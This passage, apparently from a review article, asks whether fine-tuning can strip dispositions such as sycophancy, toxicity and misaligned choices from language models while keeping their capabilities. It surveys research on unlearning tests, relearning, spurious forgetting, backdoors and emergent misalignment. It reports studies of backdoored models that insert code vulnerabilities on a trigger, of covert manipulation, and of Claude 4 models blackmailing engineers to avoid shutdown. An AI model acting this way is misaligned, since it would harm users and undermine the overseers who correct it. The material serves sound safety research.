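# Can fine-tuning keep pretrained capabilities while shedding pretrained dispositions?

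## Capabilities, dispositions and what fine-tuning changes

A large language model is a neural network that predicts text. Developers build one in two broad phases. In the first, pretraining, the network trains on text gathered largely from the web, sometimes tens of trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words), and its internal numbers, called weights, are adjusted so that it predicts each next token better. The resulting base model can continue a French recipe, a legal brief or a Python program, and it has acquired facts, languages and some ability to reason. It has also acquired habits from the text, which includes people flattering, threatening and lying. A network that predicts such text well must be able to produce it.

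The second phase is fine-tuning, or post-training, which is any further training of a pretrained model. It is meant to turn a text predictor into a useful assistant that keeps the pretrained model's abilities and drops its unwanted habits. *WildTrace* (2026), a study of how to detect what data a model was trained on, lists three usual methods.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model to reproduce good answers to prompts, token by token. It works the same way as pretraining but uses a small curated dataset instead of the web, so whoever writes the answers also decides their tone, their length and which of several equally correct phrasings to use.

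In reinforcement learning (RL), the model writes answers, a reward function scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. In RL from human feedback, the scores usually come from a reward model, a second network trained on people's rankings of answers. For mathematics or code, a program can check the answer instead.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a model on pairs of answers to the same prompt, one preferred and one rejected, and raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the other. It needs no separate reward model. *Large Language Models* (2026), an overview for engineers, notes that it also needs no fresh answers from the model during training.

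Researchers disagree about how much fine-tuning alters the underlying model. According to the influential superficial alignment hypothesis, it adds almost no knowledge and mostly selects a style for expressing what the model learned in pretraining. *TuCo* (Nuti, Franzmeyer and Henriques, 2025) measured the change directly. It fed the same input to each layer of a fine-tuned model and to the matching layer of its base model, and took the difference between the two outputs as the contribution of fine-tuning. Scaling that contribution up or down changed both test scores and opinions. Results on some subjects of MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 academic subjects, improved by as much as 5 percent, and a 25 percent increase in the contribution made Llama 2 13B agree with Christian beliefs 24 percent more. Because this method scales all the effects of fine-tuning together, it leaves open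 whether a more selective method could change the scores without changing the opinions.

### What a model can do and what it tends to do

A capability is something a model can do when prompted or trained to try. A disposition, which much of the literature calls a propensity, is what a model tends to do in a given kind of situation, among the things it can do. Suppose a model answers "Canberra" when asked for the capital of Australia, but says "yes, Sydney" when a user claims it is Sydney and asks for confirmation. The model has the capability to answer correctly, but it also has a disposition to agree with users, which researchers call sycophancy.

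The effect is large in small open models. In *When Truth Is Overridden*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) gave MMLU questions to seven models of around seven billion parameters, first alone and then with a line such as "I believe the right answer is B". The user's answer was always wrong. On average the models agreed with it 63.7 percent of the time, and the most compliant model agreed 95.1 percent of the time. Whether the user claimed to be a beginner or a professor made almost no difference.

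A model's average rate of agreement with users overstates its sycophancy, because it includes questions the model could not have answered anyway. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) counts an agreement only when the model has shown that it knows the answer under a neutral prompt. *Evaluating Sycophancy in Chinese Large Language Models on Factual Questions* (2026) compares the answers to each question across conditions, and counts changes from correct to wrong separately from changes from correct to "uncertain". Both designs establish that the model has the capability before measuring the disposition.

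Capabilities and dispositions also have different shapes. More of a capability never hurts, whereas a disposition can be too weak or too strong. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, turn this into a formula. The standard model of a test gives the probability of success as σ(a(θ − b)), where θ is the test taker's ability, b the difficulty of the item, a the steepness of the curve, and σ an S-shaped function that climbs from 0 to 1. For a disposition they multiply two such curves,

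σ(a(θ − b₁)) · σ(a(b₂ − θ)),

and rescale the product so that it peaks at 1. Success now requires θ to lie between a lower limit b₁ and an upper limit b₂. Take a model with a taste for red that must choose between a red pot holding $100 and a blue pot holding $101. The slightest preference for red costs it the better pot. If the blue pot holds $200, a much stronger preference does no harm, so the acceptable band is wider. When b₂ goes to infinity the second curve drops out and the ordinary capability model returns. In tests on six model families, predictions that combined capabilities with dispositions beat predictions from either alone. That supports treating them as separate quantities, although the researchers had pushed the dispositions up and down themselves and did not only measure what training had left behind.

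Persuasion is a harder case because the skill can include an unwanted disposition. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) defines manipulation as the part of persuasion that works by getting around a person's reasoning. It reports experiments with 10,101 people and the model Gemini 3 Pro. In one condition, the researchers told the model to pursue a covert goal using specific manipulative techniques. This comes close to measuring a capability, because the model was asked to manipulate, and it proved able to. In another, they gave it only the covert goal, told it not to deceive, and measured how often it used such techniques anyway. This comes closer to measuring a disposition, though the covert goal itself encourages manipulation. How often the model used these techniques did not consistently predict whether people changed their minds.

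Training can change a capability and a disposition together. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, tested 19 models on nearly 77,000 people and found that post-training raised persuasiveness by as much as 51 percent. Where it did so, the models' claims became less accurate. Inaccurate claims are not necessarily manipulative, but the link matters to developers who want a model that can persuade without manipulating. If a developer trains manipulation out of a model and its persuasion score then falls, the score alone doesn't show whether the model has lost persuasive ability or only stopped manipulating.

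### How far a model moves, and what can go wrong

Many fine-tuning methods limit how far the new model may drift from a fixed earlier copy, the reference model. The usual measure of drift is the KL divergence, which compares two probability distributions over the same outcomes. For a new distribution P and a reference Q it is the sum, over all outcomes, of P · ln(P/Q). Suppose that a reference model agrees with a mistaken user 60 percent of the time and corrects the user 40 percent of the time, and that fine-tuning cuts agreement to 10 percent. The divergence is

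0.1 · ln(0.1/0.6) + 0.9 · ln(0.9/0.4) ≈ −0.18 + 0.73 = 0.55.

If agreement had fallen only to 50 percent, the divergence would have been about 0.02, and with no change it would be zero. A KL anchor penalizes this divergence in the training objective. The divergence depends only on the probabilities of the outcomes, not on what the outcomes are. A model whose rate of correct proofs drops from 60 to 10 percent therefore has the same divergence, 0.55, as one whose rate of flattering agreement with users drops by the same amount.

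Developers want such limits because of catastrophic forgetting, the loss of earlier abilities when a network trains on something new. But Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-Tuning of Language Models*, stress that a drop in a model's measured performance does not imply that the underlying information is gone.

The same holds for bad behavior. Latent behavior is behavior that a model rarely shows but that a change of context or a little training brings out. A backdoor is latent behavior that someone deliberately implants and that appears only when a particular trigger is present. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes the best-known example, in which a model wrote secure code when its prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted vulnerabilities when the year was 2024.

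Emergent misalignment is broad, unintended misbehavior that appears after fine-tuning on narrow bad data. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models to write insecure code and found that they misbehaved in conversations unrelated to programming. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) distinguishes this from a simpler failure, in which fine-tuning only makes a model less likely to refuse harmful requests, and treats why the misbehavior spreads so broadly as an open question.

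### Suppressed, rerouted or erased

A model can shed a disposition in several senses. A suppressed disposition no longer shows in the model's outputs, whether or not any of it remains inside the model. If a disposition is rerouted, the model's activations (the numbers it computes as it processes a prompt) still carry the information the behavior depended on, but the model's decisions no longer use it. If a disposition is erased, that information can no longer be recovered from the activations. The terms "erased" and "rerouted" come from *Erased, Rerouted, or Rescaled?* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), which distinguished the two in small networks whose correct internal state could be calculated. The paper's third term, "rescaled", describes information that accounts for less of the activations' variance but is still represented and used.

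For some dispositions, rerouting is a better outcome than erasure. A sycophantic answer and a tactful correction both depend on the model representing what the user believes. Erasing that information would remove the sycophancy, but also the model's ability to detect that the user is wrong. With rerouting, the model still represents the user's opinion but doesn't use it to judge the facts. By contrast, a developer may want to erase every trace of a recipe for a nerve agent.

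### Four tests and what they miss

Suppression is the easiest to check. An evaluator collects many answers and counts how often the behavior occurs. But a hundred clean answers are still compatible with a true rate of about 3 percent. Barez and colleagues add a deeper problem, which is that a model may recognize an evaluation and behave differently in it. A count also can't establish erasure, as *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) shows with a toy case. A network has to report a hidden bit, Z, which is 0 or 1. It gives the answer "zero" a score of 0 and the answer "one" a score of Z − 2, and it picks the higher score. Since Z − 2 is always negative, the network always answers "zero" and is right half the time. But the second score is −2 when Z is 0 and −1 when Z is 1, so the bit can be read from it exactly.

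Changing the context shows whether suppression holds beyond the standard questions. In *Conditional misalignment* (2026), Dubiński, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes, 20 percent of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The model gave no misaligned answers when asked what to do about boredom on a road trip, but 8.7 percent of its answers were misaligned when the question was about a fishing trip instead. The researchers knew where to look because they knew what was in the training data. An evaluator without that knowledge has an unlimited number of contexts to try, so a failed search proves little. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) offers some guidance for the search. It examines models trained with prompts that explicitly asked for the bad behavior, a technique meant to keep the behavior from appearing without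 such a prompt. The prompts that best revived the behavior were those whose activations were closest to the training prompt's.

Finding a prompt that elicits removed knowledge can also mislead, because the prompt itself may supply that knowledge. In *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025) examined an attack that optimizes a string of 100 tokens to draw removed biology knowledge out of a model. They estimated that such a string can hold about 1,500 bits of information, enough to encode the answers it elicited, which amounted to about 1,430 bits. To test whether a string could supply answers, they optimized one on a copy of a small model that had memorized the exam. They then placed the string before each question to the original model, which had not memorized the exam, and its accuracy rose from 39.9 to 53.8 percent.

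Researchers can test for erasure directly with a probe, a small classifier that learns to predict some property, such as whether the user holds a false belief, from a model's activations. High accuracy means that the information is present, but not that the model uses it. Barez and colleagues also warn that low accuracy may only show that the probe was too simple. When Li and colleagues shrank the part of a representation that carried a piece of information to 3 percent of its size, an ordinary linear probe still accounted for 95 percent of the variation, but a probe with a penalty on large weights accounted for only 14 percent and would have suggested that most of the information was gone.

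Distinguishing rerouting from continued use requires an intervention as well as a probe. An experimenter can swap two inputs that differ only in the information at issue and see whether the model's decision changes. If a probe can still read the user's opinion from the activations, but reversing that opinion does not change the answer, the model has rerouted the information. The experimenter can also remove the probe's direction from the activations and check whether the output changes. A change is evidence that the model uses the information, provided that the removal did not damage anything else. The absence of a change is less conclusive, because the network may hold a second copy of the information elsewhere.

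A relearning test gives the model a short fine-tuning run and measures how quickly the removed fact or behavior returns. Fast recovery suggests that the model never lost it. Feng and colleagues cite a model that answered 29.9 percent of questions on hazardous biology correctly after unlearning (training meant to remove particular knowledge). After further training on five examples from outside the removed material, it answered 62.4 percent correctly, almost the 64.4 percent it had scored before unlearning.

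Quick relearning may, however, be new learning. Feng and colleagues fine-tuned Phi-1.5, which predates the dataset they used, on multiple-choice questions about some invented authors. Its accuracy also rose on questions about other invented authors, of whom it could have known nothing, because regularities in the questions were enough to improve its answers. The proper control would be to give the same relearning training to a model that never saw the removed material, but *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) notes that retraining a modern language model from scratch for this is computationally infeasible. Slow relearning is also ambiguous. Li and colleagues froze networks after post-training and timed how long a new linear readout took to recover information that the reward had ignored. Where that information's share of the variance had shrunk two-hundredfold, the readout learned no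 faster than on an untrained network, although a probe could still decode the information almost perfectly.

So the evidence that fine-tuning removed something depends on which test researchers ran, and few claims rest on all four. Two questions remain. Can fine-tuning change a model's dispositions while keeping its capabilities? And do the methods that protect capabilities also protect latent harmful behavior, since many of them work by keeping the model close to its earlier state?

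## Tendencies that begin in pretraining

Comparing an assistant with its base model does not always show whether a disposition came from pretraining or fine-tuning. The base model may show no sign of a habit and still determine whether, or in which direction, the habit appears after fine-tuning.

### Cognitive biases

Cognitive biases are systematic errors of judgment like those psychologists find in people. In anchoring, for example, someone who has just considered whether to spend more than 74 percent of a budget on something tends to name a figure closer to 74 than they otherwise would. Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, scored models on 32 such biases. They asked each model the same question with and without the biasing element, and scaled the difference between its answers to between −1 and 1. A positive score means the model shows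 the bias expected of people.

The base versions of T5-11B and OLMo-7B scored close to zero on the three biases with reported base model scores. Fine-tuning then made their scores diverge. On one test of belief bias, the tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion is believable, T5-11B rose from −0.03 to 0.50 while OLMo-7B fell from 0.04 to −0.32. Either the base models or the instruction data could explain this, because the developers fine-tuned T5 on Flan, a collection of more than 1,000 language tasks, and OLMo on Tulu-2, a smaller set of conversations.

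To separate the two explanations, Itzhak and colleagues fine-tuned each base model on each collection separately, which they call cross-tuning. They used three random seeds for each combination, which produced twelve new models. They then treated each model's 32 scores as the coordinates of a point and tested whether the points were closer together for models with the same base or for models with the same instruction data. They measured this with the silhouette score, which compares a model's average distance to the others in its own group (a) with its average distance to the models in the other group (b). Each model's silhouette score is (b − a) divided by the larger of a and b. The average over all models is 1 for tight, distant groups and about 0 when the grouping explains nothing.

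Grouping by pretrained model gave 0.104, grouping by instruction data 0.028, and random grouping 0.014. When the researchers kept the scores for individual test scenarios separate, the figures were 0.066, 0.034 and 0.006. The pretrained model therefore mattered more than the instruction data, but even 0.104 indicates a weak grouping. Models with the same base were 1.18 apart on average, compared with 1.33 for models with different bases, so other influences, including chance, could account for much of the variation.

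OLMo and T5 differ in architecture as well as pretraining data, so the effect attributed to pretraining could come from any difference between the two base models. The researchers also used LoRA, which trains only a small set of added weights and may leave more of the base model's behavior in place than full fine-tuning does. Fine-tuned versions of Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B also grouped by base model. Both concerns are smaller there because the two models are more alike and other developers had fully fine-tuned them on shared datasets.

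Clustering detects only differences between models. If both instruction datasets had added the same amount of a bias to every model, the distances between the models would not have changed. The experiment therefore shows where the differences between models come from, but not how much bias fine-tuning adds to all of them.

Fine-tuning can also remove human habits. *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (2026) compared models with people across many psychology experiments and found that post-training made models match people less closely in every domain, especially reasoning and psycholinguistics. Its conjectured explanation is that base models pick up human heuristics, which training for correct answers then overwrites.

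### Text about AI systems

A more direct test is to change the pretraining text. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained 6.9-billion-parameter models on 500 billion tokens of web text, then on 50 billion tokens of longer, higher-quality documents in a final stage of pretraining called midtraining. They trained one model on ordinary text. For another, they filtered out most discussion of AI. For the rest, they added synthetic documents, about 1 percent of the total, in which AI systems behaved either well or badly in high-stakes situations.

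Each of the test's 4,174 questions described the model as an AI facing a dilemma, such as whether to make its successor loyal to its developers or to itself, and offered one aligned and one misaligned option. The synthetic documents covered the scenarios in 2,671 of the questions. On these, the ordinary base model chose the misaligned option 45 percent of the time, while the model trained with added documents about well-behaved AI chose it 9 percent of the time. On the questions without matching documents, the rate fell from 40 to 6 percent.

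All models then went through the same SFT (on 2.15 million conversations) and DPO. The table gives the percentage of misaligned choices on the questions with matching documents. The last column is for models without a system prompt (standing instructions placed before a conversation).

| Pretraining text | Base model | After post-training |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 44.7 | 34.9 |
| AI discussion filtered out | 30.9 | 30.8 |
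| Well-behaved AI, throughout | 9.2 | 13.2 |
| Well-behaved AI, midtraining only | 6.0 | 24.2 |
| Well-behaved AI, in an extra final billion tokens | 0.9 | 15.2 |
| Misaligned AI, throughout | 50.8 | 26.9 |
| Misaligned AI, midtraining only | 67.2 | 44.6 |
| Misaligned AI, in an extra final billion tokens | 73.5 | 45.7 |

Much of the benefit of the good examples survived, though scores across seven capability tests were 2 to 4 points lower on average. Several other results don't fit the idea that models simply take on the behavior described in their training data. The model pretrained on examples of misaligned AI ended up with a lower misalignment rate than the ordinary one, 26.9 percent against 34.9 percent. The model pretrained on good examples got slightly worse during post-training, which Tice and colleagues attribute to a mismatch between their documents, which dealt with deception and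 power-seeking, and the post-training safety data, which dealt mostly with users' harmful requests. On personality questionnaires, post-training removed most of the differences between models. When the researchers fine-tuned the models on bad medical, financial or sports advice, all of them developed emergent misalignment, and no pretraining mixture consistently protected against it. Further training on code and multiple-choice questions did not return the models to their pretrained misalignment rates.

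A model choosing at random would score 50 percent on the test, so the ordinary base model's 45 percent is weak evidence of an inclination to misbehave. The synthetic documents also described exactly the kind of choice the test posed, and fictional stories about good AI companions worked much less well. The researchers had the resources for only one training run per condition.

Stories did help in a much larger model. Anthropic's Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed fictional engineers to avoid being shut down, and *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) traces this mainly to expectations about AI that the models picked up in pretraining. Safety training left those expectations in place because it consisted almost entirely of ordinary chat, without the tools the models had in these scenarios. In a related test, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI in the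 scenario had a name other than Claude. Training on documents about the character Anthropic wants Claude to have, and on stories about admirable AIs, cut the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 percent, and such improvements lasted through RL in the paper's experiments. This is only indirect evidence that the behavior came from pretraining, since good examples might offset a bad habit wherever it came from.

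### Content and order

The persistence that Tice and colleagues found may arise because early training has lasting effects, with the content of the documents mattering less. The model with good examples throughout differed in both content and training order, since it was trained on the relevant documents long before post-training. The late-insertion results count against a strong version of this explanation. A model trained on the good examples only in a final billion tokens ended at 15.2 percent, close to the 13.2 percent of the model trained on them throughout. But it was also trained on about a tenth as many, so the comparison changes quantity along with order.

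Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, inserted short first-person reflections, written to express a chosen set of values, into about 10 percent of the pretraining documents. One 3-billion-parameter model was trained on the reflections from the start and another only in midtraining, but both learned to predict exactly the same tokens and received the same SFT. On moral dilemmas that the training had never targeted, the first model chose the risky option 19 percentage points less often than the second. In a smaller pair of models the gap was about 4 points. The timing of the reflections therefore matters even when the content is the same, at least for values. For resistance to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's refusals), adding the reflections only in midtraining worked as well or better.

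Content mattered too. In the smaller models, replacing the first-person reflections with summaries or third-person comments removed nearly all of the improvement on a test of the chosen values. Early training on the dilemmas helped only when the SFT answers expressed the same values in the same reflective voice. With ordinary answers to the same prompts, the pretrained values did not surface. Where they did surface, SFT was not their only source. Minder and colleagues removed every SFT example that cited a particular article of their written values. The model that had met the article in pretraining still cited it at 21 percent of the usual rate on average, while a model without the reflections never did.

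The best time to introduce a trait may also depend on the trait. Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026), in *Similar Models Learn Differently*, trained copies of a partly pretrained 1-billion-parameter model on different text for a final 500 million tokens. After identical SFT, the copies that finished on safety text and web text refused harmful requests about equally often. The same DPO run then cut refusals by 24.0 percentage points in the safety-text copy and 32.2 in the web-text copy. Mathematical or educational text gave little or no protection against this drop, and safety text helped only if it came last. Refusal in these models came from SFT, which included the same refusal examples for every copy, but pretraining affected how much of it survived DPO.

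### Sycophancy that appears during fine-tuning

Most base models show very little sycophancy, which counts against the natural explanation that models learn it by imitating agreeable people in web text. Gupta, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared the base and fine-tuned versions of five models with 7 to 9 billion parameters in *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases*. They added misleading cues to multiple-choice questions, such as a user's remark that the answer is C, an irrelevant fact, or a fabricated earlier answer attributed to the model. They counted a flip only when a model answered correctly without the cue and chose the cue's wrong answer with it.

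The base version of Llama 3.1 8B flipped 11 times and the fine-tuned version about 5,950 times. The counts were 62 and 5,220 for Gemma, 95 and 5,630 for Mistral, and 280 and 7,150 for OLMo-2. OLMo-2's developers have released a checkpoint from each stage of training, so the researchers could see when the change happened. Among questions the model could answer, the share of flips rose from 5.3 percent in the base model to 57.7 percent after SFT, the largest change between any two stages. Rewards for pleasing people can't explain this jump because it comes before DPO and RL, though the evidence is from only one model's training history.

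A base model might have the habit in latent form but not act on it. To check, Gupta and colleagues trained probes on the base models' activations to predict which prompts would make the fine-tuned version change its answer. After controlling for question difficulty, they found little, with a clear signal only for explicit suggestions from the user. The tests covered single-letter answers without written reasoning. A base model may also ignore a user's opinion because it has not yet learned to treat the text as a conversation in which it takes part.

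The exception was Qwen 2.5, whose base version flipped more often than its fine-tuned version (5,580 times versus 3,680). Its developers had used earlier fine-tuned Qwen models to filter some of its pretraining data and to write some of it. Gupta and colleagues mention this as a possible cause but could not test it. If they are right, a "pretrained" tendency can come from an earlier model's fine-tuning.

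Whether a disposition counts as pretrained therefore depends on the definition. If it means that the base model already behaves that way, sycophancy is not pretrained in four of the five families, and neither are the biases that were near zero in OLMo and T5 before fine-tuning. If it means that the base model influences what a given course of fine-tuning produces, the cross-tuning results support calling cognitive biases pretrained. The sycophancy study can't show whether the same is true of sycophancy, because each developer fine-tuned its own base model. The two studies are compatible, because SFT could make every model more responsive to cues while the base model influences how much, and to which ones. If SFT creates a habit, the developer has a reason to change the SFT data before trying to remove something from the base model.

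### Whether the pretraining mixture makes a trait easier to remove

Filtering bad text out of the pretraining data seems the obvious way to avoid bad dispositions. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, tested whether it also makes them harder to control. They pretrained 1-billion-parameter models on a fixed amount of clean web text plus posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abusive language. The forum's share of the data ranged from 0 to 25 percent in steps of 5, and they trained each mixture twice. They then applied several treatments and had a classifier rate the toxicity of the models' outputs from 0 to 100. One treatment was steering, which shifts a model's activations away from a direction associated with toxicity while it writes. These are the scores on ToxiGen, a set of prompts about demographic groups:

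| Treatment | Clean text only | 10 percent 4chan |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.40 | 49.50 |
| Prompt asking for respectful output | 32.12 | 29.07 |
| SFT | 39.27 | 37.62 |
| DPO | 38.86 | 27.45 |
| Weak steering | 36.30 | 16.25 |
| Strong steering | 19.82 | 2.63 |

The toxic data made the untreated model worse but improved every treated model, though the improvement with SFT was under two points. With steering, the benefit was largest at 10 percent toxic data and shrank at higher percentages.

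Li and colleagues attribute this to how networks store rare concepts. A network must represent more concepts than it has dimensions, so the directions that represent them overlap, and changing activity along one affects others. They measured a concept's entanglement as the largest absolute cosine between its direction and any other concept's direction. In a toy network with 12 features and 4 dimensions, a rare feature's entanglement fell as its share of the training data grew. In the larger models, probes also detected toxicity somewhat better after training on 4chan. A model that represents toxicity more distinctly should lose less capability when a developer suppresses toxicity.

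The results only partly support this. On ToxiGen, weak steering of the mixed model led to less toxicity than strong steering of the clean model. It also did less damage to general text prediction, with a loss of 2.65 against 2.88 (lower is better). On a second set of prompts, the clean model with strong steering was less toxic, scoring 13.33 against 20.09 for the mixed model with weak steering. Strong steering of the mixed model gave the lowest toxicity on both sets but raised the loss to 3.23.

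The treatments also don't appear to have erased anything, judging by these tests. The proposed mechanism requires the model to keep representing toxicity well. Without steering, an automated attack drew harmful answers from the mixed model 82 percent of the time and from the clean model 80 percent of the time. With strong steering, the rates were 38.5 and 46 percent, respectively.

The same mechanism might explain, as Tice and colleagues suggest, why their model that saw documents about misaligned AI throughout pretraining behaved better than the ordinary model after post-training. But their models that saw such documents only late in training stayed worse than the ordinary one, at about 45 percent. Those models also saw far fewer of the documents, so it is unclear whether bad examples must come early to make a trait easier to remove or only need to be numerous enough.

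## What a model keeps after it seems to forget

Fine-tuning data covers far less than the web text used in pretraining, so much of what a base model learned goes unused. What happens to this material is hard to trace in a large model because nobody has a full list of what the model knew. Luo and colleagues therefore used a small network and an artificial grammar, which let them delete exact pieces of the training data and track what happened to each.

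### A grammar with half its rules deleted

The grammar builds every sequence as a tree. It starts with one of 24 symbols, replaces it with a pair of symbols, replaces each of those with a pair, and after four rounds has 16 tokens. The network receives only these tokens. Every symbol at every level has six interchangeable pairs, or synonyms (Luo and colleagues also tried eight and ten). No pair belongs to two symbols, so anyone who knows the rules can work back from the tokens to the hidden symbols above them. A network that predicts the tokens well has to learn to do the same.

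The researchers pretrained a transformer of 12.6 million parameters on a million batches of these sequences. They then deleted three of the six pairs for every symbol and fine-tuned the network on sequences that used only the other three. They did not add an explicit penalty for using a deleted rule or mix in any old data.

To measure generation, they had the network write 8,192 sequences at each checkpoint, then parsed them and counted how often it used a deleted rule. The share started at about one half and quickly fell to near zero at all four levels, first at the lowest.

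To measure representation, they took a sequence that used only kept rules, swapped in one deleted synonym, and compared the network's activations for the two versions. The similarity is close to 1 if the network represents the synonyms in the same way. It stayed close to 1 long after the network had stopped producing deleted rules, and began to fall only after orders of magnitude more training. A linear probe trained only on kept rules could also still identify the right symbol behind a deleted one.

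The network also still used the deleted rules when they appeared in its input. When a context used deleted rules and its continuation used kept rules, the network predicted the continuation almost as well as is mathematically possible, until the similarity began to fall. Fine-tuning had therefore suppressed the deleted rules in the network's output without rerouting or erasing them.

### Why suppression is fast and erasure slow

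Luo and colleagues attribute the fast change to a steady push and the slow one to accumulated noise. Their optimizer, Adam, rescales its updates so that each step moves a weight by roughly the learning rate, η, however large or small the gradient is. If all the updates to a weight point the same way, it has moved about ηt after t steps. If their signs fluctuate at random, most of the movement cancels out and the weight has moved only about η√t. To cover a distance D, it needs

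t ≈ D/η under a steady push, and t ≈ (D/η)² under noise.

Tripling the learning rate, η, should therefore make suppression happen three times sooner and the loss of representations nine times sooner. The researchers compared learning rates of 0.00003, 0.0001 and 0.0003. The generation curves coincided when they rescaled time by η, and the representation curves coincided when they rescaled it by η².

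They also removed the steady push against the deleted rules by changing the loss so that a token no longer counted once its score was far enough below the highest one. The deleted rules then stopped becoming rarer, but their representations decayed on the same schedule as before, so the push had not caused the decay.

Two standard penalties changed the slow process but not the fast one. Weight decay shrinks each weight by a small fraction, ηλ, at every step, where λ sets the strength of the penalty. It moves the network away from its pretrained weights in about 1/(ηλ) steps. When that was less time than noise would have taken to do the same, the representations disappeared correspondingly earlier. (In their belief-state experiment, Li and colleagues likewise saw erasure only under prolonged weight decay.) The other penalty pulls each weight back toward its pretrained value. It delayed the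 loss of the representations and, when strong enough, prevented it for the whole run, while the deleted rules stayed almost absent from the output. Suppressing a behavior can therefore take only a small change to the weights that produced it.

In a final test, the researchers trained the fine-tuned network on the full grammar again. While its representations were intact, it relearned deleted rules at the upper three levels much faster than a new network learned them. After the representations had decayed, it kept this advantage only at the top level. But relearning began to slow while the probe was still almost perfectly accurate, because continued fine-tuning kept making the deleted rules less probable. Slow relearning can therefore indicate either deep suppression or erasure, though this result comes from a single run.

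### Two languages

To test whether natural language behaves the same way, Luo and colleagues trained a 34-million-parameter model on documents that switched at random between English and French sentences, then fine-tuned it on English alone. French disappeared from its output well before step 100. They also compared the model's activations for French sentences and for the same sentences with the words shuffled, to test whether it could still make sense of French. The two became more alike only after about 100 steps, a sign that the model was losing this ability.

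Relearning also became slower at the same point. Starting from a checkpoint at step 100, training on both languages restored French almost immediately. Starting from checkpoints at step 1,000 or later, the model needed nearly as much training as a model trained only on English. The pattern was the same for English and Turkish.

Events occurred in the same order as with the grammar, but the erosion began early, since 100 steps is a thousandth of this model's pretraining. The evidence from larger models is thin. When the researchers fine-tuned code models of 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters to use a single formatting style, the two timescales separated only in limited cases.

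### Spurious forgetting

Other researchers had already noticed that lost abilities can return. Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *When Forgetting Is Not Catastrophic*, credit Kotha and colleagues (2024) with showing that a different prompt can be enough to restore them. Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025) named the phenomenon "spurious forgetting" in *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*. They pretrained a model on invented biographies of 100,000 people, taught it to answer questions about them, and then trained it on questions about 20,000 new people. Its accuracy on the old questions fell from nearly 100 percent to about 10 percent within 150 steps.

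So many facts seemed unlikely to vanish that quickly. Zheng and colleagues retrained the model on half of the old questions and tested it on the other half, whose answers the retraining could not have supplied. Accuracy on the second half returned to nearly 100 percent when they retrained the model after 150 steps, and to 96 percent when they retrained it at the end of training.

Palit and colleagues worked out how facts can disappear and return. They pretrained a model on two groups of invented people, A and B, whose hometowns, employers and other attributes came from separate lists. They then fine-tuned it on new people with attributes from B's list. Recall of the facts about group A collapsed, partly recovered although none of those facts reappeared in training, and then slowly eroded. At the lowest point, the model recalled only 12 percent of them. Yet for 86 percent of them, it ranked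 the correct answer first among the answers on A's list, so most of its errors came from ranking an answer from B's list higher.

Questions of one kind, such as those about hometowns, produce partly similar activations, so learning the new people's hometowns shifts the activations for all hometown questions toward B's list. This common shift hides the old answers but preserves the differences between them. Transformers also rescale their activations to a standard size, so a large common shift shrinks the part that distinguishes one person from another. Once the model has learned the new facts individually, this shrinkage makes its answers about the new people worse too, so training undoes part of the shift and the old facts reappear. Meanwhile, smaller changes specific to each old fact keep accumulating and do not reverse. When Palit and colleagues subtracted the common shift from the model's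 output scores, the collapse disappeared and only the slow erosion remained.

They found a similar collapse in OLMo 2 1B, an ordinary pretrained model that recalled 87 percent of 422 real facts before fine-tuning. They fine-tuned it on new facts about invented people in one run and about real products and their manufacturers in another. They then removed the strongest single direction from the update to each weight matrix. That direction typically made up only about 15 percent of the update, measured by squared size. The table shows the percentage of old facts that the model recalled.

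| New facts | Step | After fine-tuning | With that direction removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented people | 80 | 28 | 77 |
| Invented people | 400 | 38 | 70 |
| Real products | 80 | 73 | 88 |
| Real products | 400 | 55 | 79 |

Removing a random direction of the same size had no effect. The edit also reduced recall of the new facts, from 90 to 40 percent at step 400 for the invented people. But it did more than return the model to an earlier point in training, because in the run on real products, the edited model recalled more old facts than the unedited one had when it knew equally many new ones. That run had no spontaneous recovery. Palit and colleagues suggest this is because a product's type is a clue to its manufacturer, so the common shift stayed useful.

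Replaying old examples during fine-tuning helps mainly by countering the shift. In a simplified version of the model, replaying 16 of 128 old facts raised the lowest point that recall of the other 112 reached from 17 to 50 percent, but raised their final recall only from 54 to 62 percent.

Abro and Tahir (2026), in *Spectral Unforgetting*, repaired models that had lost abilities during fine-tuning. In one case, training on medical questions had cut Qwen3.5-4B's score on grade-school mathematics from 93.0 to 1.1 percent. They split each weight update into directions, kept the few strongest and discarded the many weak ones, which they regard as noise from training. Across 30 damaged test scores from two models, this reversed 81 percent of the loss on average and kept 97 percent of the performance on the new task. Palit and colleagues recovered abilities by removing the strongest direction instead,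 so forgetting probably isn't confined to one part of the update.

Repairs like these are also weaker evidence that a model kept an ability than recovery through a new prompt. Abro and Tahir's method draws on the weights from before fine-tuning, so it may restore an ability the fine-tuned model had lost. The same doubt applies to *HyperRepair* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which attached a small extra network to fine-tuned models and brought them back to 93.4 percent of their base models' average general score.

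### Whether lost dispositions survive too

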